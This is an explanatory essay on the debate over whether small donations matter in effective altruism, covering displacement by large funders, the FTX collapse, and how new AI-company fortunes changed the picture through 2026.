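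Another commenter found waiting "highly implausible" as a policy for AI risk, and asked why anyone would fund anything now, rather than raise money and hold it, if much better opportunities were coming. Waiting could make sense in global poverty, where a fund growing at 7% a year can buy 107 bed nets next year instead of 100 today. But private research and development in AI had grown by 27% a year since 2015, and the commenter doubted that alignment work had kept pace. Even well-invested money would be useless if it arrived after the decisive period.

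The first part of this goes too far, because Todd had said only that better projects than CEPI were coming, not that they would beat everything Open Philanthropy already funded. The part about time is harder to answer, and people later tried to calculate how much it mattered. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) A different model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives an optimal rate that never exceeds 5%, even if AGI comes soon, though its creator admits that the model is wrong. Ugarte put the whole movement's actual spending rate at about 1.4%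 in July 2022.

*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, by Tristan Cook, calculates how a large funder's slow spending reduces the value of a small donation. Cook assumes that the funder always fills the gap at a charity, so a small gift there only saves the funder money. He also assumes that the funder spends a constant fraction f of its starting capital each year until AGI arrives after t years, when money stops being useful. By then the funder has spent a share of its capital equal to f × t, up to a maximum of 1. The small gift is worth that share of its apparent value, because the rest of the money it frees is never spent.

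If the funder spends 5% of its money a year and AGI arrives in ten years, it will have spent half by then. In that case, a gift to a charity rated at 7 times the value of cash is worth only 3.5 times, and the donor would do better giving to a charity that the large funder ignores and that is rated at 5 times.

Nobody knows f or t, so Cook averaged over a range of guesses for each. Cook built the model after July 2022, when Open Philanthropy published a target of spending 8 to 10% of the relevant assets a year on work like GiveWell's. Cook gave Open Philanthropy about a 20% chance of meeting or exceeding that rate. Forecasts at the time on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039. Using those forecasts, Cook found that a gift to GiveWell's top charities kept about 55% of its apparent value. If AGI instead had a 25% chance of arriving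 by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, the gift kept about 35%.

Those dates reflect what forecasters believed at the time, and Cook later noted that the Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the dates, but its size depends on strong assumptions, especially that the large funder displaces every dollar and never speeds up its spending. Cook thought the real effect was probably smaller than the calculation suggested. After a reader objected that the world might change slowly after AGI, Cook allowed for about a 40% chance that the funder would still have time to use its remaining money, which raised the result by about five percentage points.

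Even at the harsher figure of 35%, a gift to a top charity rated at 7 times the value of cash is still worth about 2.5 times, compared with 1 for GiveDirectly by definition. Cook therefore advised looking for charities just below the large funder's bar, at 5 to 7 times the value of cash.

### Whether money or people are scarcer

Todd suggested a better version of the red-team's argument, based on the funding overhang. Money and skilled work are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful, so if there is far more money than skilled work, the next dollar may do very little. But he thought effective altruism could still spend billions more reasonably cost-effectively without recruiting anyone. The interest on its funds came to perhaps $2.5 billion a year, about 0.003% of world output, and he would have been surprised if that were enough to pay for everything worth doing.

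One commenter doubted that the movement had more money than talent. Its members had a median age of 27, so most of their earning years lay ahead, and probably fewer than 30% of the 500 members most capable of making a fortune were trying to. The commenter would rather the movement lose all its wealth than lose all but one of its members.

Someone else pointed out that this doesn't settle the choice between donating and direct work, because people who could earn a lot could also give a lot. The choice depends on whether a person does more good working at one of these organisations than their donations could do by paying somebody else. The answer varies by cause. A bed-net charity can turn money into nets with few extra staff, while an AI safety group that needs an experienced research leader may find nobody to hire at any likely salary. The shortage of people therefore weakens the case for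 small donations much more in longtermism than in global health, although Todd most wanted the money to go to longtermism.

### The disagreement in one formula

Neither Todd nor the author of the red-team wrote it this way, but their differences fit into a single expression for the value of a small gift:

value = (1 − p)·a + p·s·r

Here p is the chance that a large funder displaces the gift, and a is how much good an extra dollar does at the charity if that doesn't happen. If the gift is displaced, s is the share of the displaced money that the funder eventually spends in time to matter, and r is how much good that later spending does. A value of 1 means the gift does as much good as the donor first expected.

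Suppose a charity can use the money well (a = 1), and a funder displaces gifts 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and later makes grants that are nearly as good (r = 0.9). If the funder eventually spends 90% of what it saves (s = 0.9), the gift is worth 0.2 + 0.648, or about 0.85. If it spends only 10% (s = 0.1) and nothing else changes, the gift's value falls by about two thirds, to 0.2 + 0.072, or about 0.27.

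For a research group that has nobody left to hire, a might be 0.2. With s at 0.9, the gift is still worth about 0.69, because the funder moves most of the money somewhere better. With s at 0.1, it is worth about 0.11. The red-team's bleakest conclusion therefore holds only if the charity has no room to grow and the funder also hardly ever spends what it saves. These inputs are only illustrations, but they fit the author's own doubt that the loss could be tenfold.

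A worried donor can instead give to GiveDirectly, which the author had allowed as an exception. But if GiveDirectly does a seventh as much good as a top charity, switching to it does more good only when the gift to the top charity would keep less than a seventh of its value, or about 0.14. In the examples above, that happens only at 0.11.

### What they agreed on

Todd accepted the red-team's main advice and noted that his own introduction had said something similar. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he put earning to give for top causes at about the 98th percentile of useful things a person might do, and the best direct work between the 99.5th and the 99.9th. Applied Divinity Studies could agree that the best direct work ranks higher and still doubt that donating belonged so near the top.

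Todd's list of gifts that might beat a foundation's also overlapped with the author's. Both included small grants to people the donor knows and spending on one's own training, though Todd didn't think fear of bad publicity kept foundations away from many good projects. He added American political campaigns, many of which can't take more than $5,000 from one person. At a reader's suggestion, he later added matching schemes run by outsiders, such as employers and Facebook, where a small gift can direct money that would otherwise have gone to an ordinary charity.

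Todd and the red-team differed over donors who have no unusual friends to fund and no time for research. Todd thought these donors could do a lot of good by giving to the LTFF or simply adding to Open Philanthropy's grants. The red-team had singled out those gifts as probably adding little.

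## How the argument fared from 2022 to 2026

Within a year of the exchange, more than a third of the $46 billion that Todd had counted was gone. Some charities had been short of money even before then.

### Gaps in a rich year

In February, Townsend (2022) responded to doubts about small donations in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, written on behalf of Giving What We Can. He compared donating with what people would otherwise do with the money, such as renovating a kitchen. By that standard, saving a life for about $5,000 was a bargain, however rich the billionaires were. This comparison doesn't address the red-team's suspicion that the $5,000 might only save a billionaire $5,000. Townsend responded to that objection in an appendix, with better evidence.

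GiveWell had carried over more than $110 million from 2021 because Open Philanthropy had greatly increased its grants. That year's small gifts seemed only to have added to the unspent money, and the same thing could happen again once GiveWell had spent it. But Open Philanthropy had said it would give about $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023, and that "modest fluctuations" in small donors' giving would not change this. If a funder fixes its grant in advance, another $1,000 from someone else does not reduce that year's grant, so GiveWell has $1,000 more, though it may take a while to spend it. This policy was close to the fixed budget that Applied Divinity Studies had said Open Philanthropy did not have. However, it covered only two years, and Open Philanthropy could still consider small donors' giving when it set the next figure.

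Townsend had less to offer on longtermist charities. A reader asked him for an example of AI safety work that the LTFF would fund if it had more money. The reply was about university pay scales. Applied Divinity Studies had asked much the same question three months earlier.

Someone who worked with new charities in the Charity Entrepreneurship incubation programme thought it made little sense to ask whether the whole movement was short of money. GiveWell usually looked for charities that could absorb $10 million a year or more, since evaluating ten that could each use $1 million would take ten times the work. An excellent small poverty charity could therefore go unfunded, while donors assumed GiveWell would have supported it if it were good. A project in London could also raise far more than the same project in Abuja. Grantmakers disputed parts of this. One said that several large funds wanted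 to support biosecurity and lacked only good proposals, and that the LTFF had recently accepted a high proportion of its applicants.

By September people were also making the complaint about global health, where GiveWell had directed $529 million in 2021, more than double the previous year's total. In *We’re still (extremely) funding constrained*, Luke Freeman (2022) argued, partly in verse, that GiveWell could not fully fund its top charities and that the Against Malaria Foundation still had a funding gap. GiveWell had not expected to spend down its reserves until 2023, so the shortage seems to have come early. However, Freeman gave no figures, and his job as head of Giving What We Can was to encourage donations.

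By July 2022, Todd had also posted *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, in which he gave up the term. When a reader complained that posts like this often left out 80,000 Hours' role in spreading the problem, Todd said he hadn't meant to suggest that he played no part in it.

### The FTX money

Sempere's *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* cites a Forbes estimate from mid-2022 that put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion. By September the FTX Foundation had given away $160 million, or about 0.7% of that. By another count, in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*, the FTX Future Fund, which made longtermist grants, gave more than $190 million between February and November. Observers had expected it to supply up to 40% of the movement's longtermist grants that year. When asked in October why he had not set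 up an endowment, Bankman-Fried replied that he was "not liquid enough". FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and he was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

People in the movement had seen part of the danger. Besides warning that FTX could lose 80% of its value, Todd had pointed out in July 2021 that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as volatile as Facebook stock and made up most of the movement's financial risk. 80,000 Hours published his advice that individual donors should invest in assets unlikely to fall at the same time. In the November post he described small donors as a form of insurance, because their savings could keep the work going if the large foundations spent all their money within a few decades and no new billionaires appeared. A commenter on the red-team noted that about half the movement's wealth depended on particular people,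 and that FTX's valuation would plummet if its founders disappeared.

These warnings were about market crashes, competitors and bad luck. An 80% fall would have left $3.3 billion of the $16.5 billion in Todd's table. None of the warnings covered fraud by the founders, and donors had little reason to look for it while arguing about how to spend the money.

FTX's collapse meant that displaced donations lost more of their value. Suppose that in the summer of 2022 a small donor gave $1,000 to a charity whose budget FTX would otherwise have filled. FTX gave $1,000 less, and in November the money it had kept went into the bankruptcy. Applied Divinity Studies had worried that such a gift might really be a donation to Dustin Moskovitz, but this one in effect went to FTX's creditors. With the inputs used earlier for a typical charity, including an 80% chance of displacement, a gift keeps only 0.2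 of its apparent value if the funder's savings are lost this way, compared with 0.85 if the funder eventually spends most of what it saves.

A charity that had received the $1,000 from an ordinary donor had a small advantage over FTX's grantees, because it didn't have to worry that a court might order it to return the money. But a donor who had held back because FTX seemed to be paying for everything was in a better position, because they still had $1,000 to give in December, when charities badly needed it. So for charities that FTX would have funded, the red-team's advice against topping up turned out well, even though its premise that there was plenty of money was wrong.

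### What was left

On 10 November 2022 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments until it understood the situation, probably for about a month, and would then raise its funding bar. Todd had said that the bar would change with the amount of money available. A small gift that displaced an Open Philanthropy grant was now more valuable, because the money it freed would go to a project that had to meet a higher standard.

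Open Philanthropy's own resources had also shrunk. Inside Philanthropy reported that Moskovitz's net worth had fallen from $21 billion to $12 billion in a year. (It calls this a 59% fall, but it is 43%.) Taking FTX out of Todd's table and valuing Moskovitz's fortune at $12 billion, with 90% of it committed as before, reduces the total from $46.1 billion to $17.9 billion. Todd's formula for the overhang then gives:

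($17.9 billion × 2%) − $225 million = $133 million a year

His figures were $125 million for 2015 and $775 million for 2021, so by his own method, six years of growth in the surplus had disappeared. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because estimates of Moskovitz's wealth varied a lot. Moskovitz thought Bloomberg's estimate was close but left out about $3 billion already in foundations, while Forbes's was about half of Bloomberg's.

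The spending rate that Applied Divinity Studies had used as evidence that money was not the constraint looked low largely because the total included paper wealth that nobody could have spent. Open Philanthropy had distributed $500 million by August 2022, or 2.8% of $17.9 billion, which is close to the 3% a year that the movement's leaders had favoured in 2020.

Staff time may also have been a constraint. Sempere doubted whether Open Philanthropy had enough staff to evaluate another $100 million of grants a year, which fits the red-team's view that the foundation funded whatever it had time to assess. One forum member suggested a public list of projects that had lost FTX money, so that small donors could pick the ones they understood. The same person worried that untrained donors would make difficult decisions badly and in public.

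The head of One for the World, a charity that recruits donors, hoped people would again respect earning to give, which means choosing high-paid work to donate. At a 2021 conference, people who had done this said they felt completely undervalued. The organisers had initially rejected one of them, who also sat on the boards of charities in the movement. 80,000 Hours revised its advice in May 2023 because of the collapse, and a note at the top of Todd's July 2021 article now directs readers to the changes.

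### Work that large funders left to others

In 2021 a grantmaker at EA Funds resisted the red team's advice to fund what foundations found too awkward, but by 2024 the advice looked better.

That year Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported. According to one forum member, this was because Good Ventures wanted to "pick their battles", not because Open Philanthropy had decided that the areas deserved less money. Moskovitz wrote that he was "explicitly pro-funding by others" and would prefer someone who felt strongly about the work to "take the wheel".

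A small donation to an area that Good Ventures will not fund does not displace Good Ventures' money, so its effect is whatever good the charity can do with it. The lack of a grant also was not a sign that a project was poor, since Open Philanthropy's staff could think well of work that their main donor did not want to support.

The LTFF presented itself as one way to fill such gaps. In late 2024 one of its fund managers argued that it needed well over $1 million a year:

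- **What $1 million buys.** It pays for about ten person-years at $100,000 each. Split evenly between training and research, it might support five to ten people moving into the field and two to five full-time independent researchers.
- **What it costs elsewhere.** The same money would deliver about 200,000 to 250,000 bed nets.
- **Who applies.** In each cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, usually more than two thirds of the participants ask the LTFF for money.
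- **Why they don't go elsewhere.** Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, so it would not fund people who needed less.

The fund manager also said that many funders were too worried about publicity to support controversial work, and that the LTFF could take over areas that others had left for reasons unrelated to the areas' likely impact. This was a fundraising appeal, and the list shows what $1 million would pay for, but not that the work is better than bed nets. Townsend's reader had asked in 2022 what the LTFF would do with more money, and the list does answer that question. It also supports the red-team's point that processing small grants costs large foundations too much.

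In the 2022 discussion of funding gaps, one commenter argued that a large funder would soon notice and fill any gap simple enough to put in a table. The red-team had made the same assumption. The commenter later said that this was "definitely no longer the case", because the big funders had become less thorough about comparing projects' cost-effectiveness and had left good ones unfunded.

Another commenter thought that AI safety research charities had plenty of money while groups that lobby for legislation were still short of it, and that individual donors should therefore move their giving to lobbying. Todd's 2021 list for small donors had also included political campaigns.

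### The AI fortunes

By the end of 2025 people were again discussing a large influx of money, this time from employees of AI companies. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, posted on the forum that December, compares the mood with early 2022, when members were starting to consider how sudden wealth was changing the movement. The FTX collapse cut that discussion short. One commenter wondered how much of an extra $300 million to $400 million a year would reach open grant programmes or work on the movement itself. The commenter thought there was little to discuss if most of it went to GiveWell's charities and other established groups.

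The sums grew much larger in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion, more than twice Todd's total for the whole movement in 2021.

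Much less of this money has reached charities. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported in October that Anthropic's share filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no settled timing or recipients. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, but many cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own.

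The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, is the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that it gave away about $41 million that year. That is 0.025% of its assets, well below the 1% that Todd had thought was too low.

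| Source of money | Value on paper | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion pledged | Pledges revocable, recipients undecided |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $50 billion at the last private share price | Planned: 5% of the company's shares |
| Anthropic's employees | No reliable total | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million granted in 2025, faster in 2026 |
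| Coefficient Giving | Not given | More than $8 billion directed since 2014, and $1 billion committed to GiveWell in July 2026 |

The OpenAI Foundation does seem to be speeding up its grantmaking. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-generated article, says that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million. If that is right, the approved grants equal about 0.6% of its assets. Some of its money also goes to causes that effective altruists rarely support. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes $50 million in grants, announced in October, for 163 American nonprofits working on community services, the arts and local journalism. Grants like these hardly compete with small donations to bed nets or AI safety research.

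Unlike FTX's, the new wealth has a market price, because Anthropic is a listed company with published accounts. The FTX figure came from a private funding round. But the new fortunes still depend heavily on a single industry. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A fall in AI shares would therefore hurt both the movement's largest established donors and its prospective new ones, so Todd's 2021 advice to hold different assets from the big donors still applies.

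Coefficient Giving's response supports Todd on displacement. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the foundation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends". The foundation is speeding up its spending rather than leaving money unspent because others are giving more, and it began before most of the new money had arrived. Its larger commitment to GiveWell also reflected an expectation that similar work would receive considerably more funding in future.

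The prospect of large new donations has led to different advice for small donors than in 2021. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project that detects new pathogens, reasoned that if the charities he cared about would soon receive much more money, his donations would do more good before it arrived, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. In one of his examples, $100,000 would increase funding by 9% that year but by only 1% the next, which implies that funding would rise from about $1.1 million to $10 million. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

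Kaufman knew that Anthropic might fail, that a share listing could take years and that its employees might prefer other causes. The listing has since happened, but the employees may still prefer other causes. If they do, donors who have already given everything will have nothing left to give during a funding shortage like the one in late 2022.

Berger does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", and sees a lot of room for other funders. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects quite a lot of new money for animals, and thinks midsize donors will play an outsize role in providing it.
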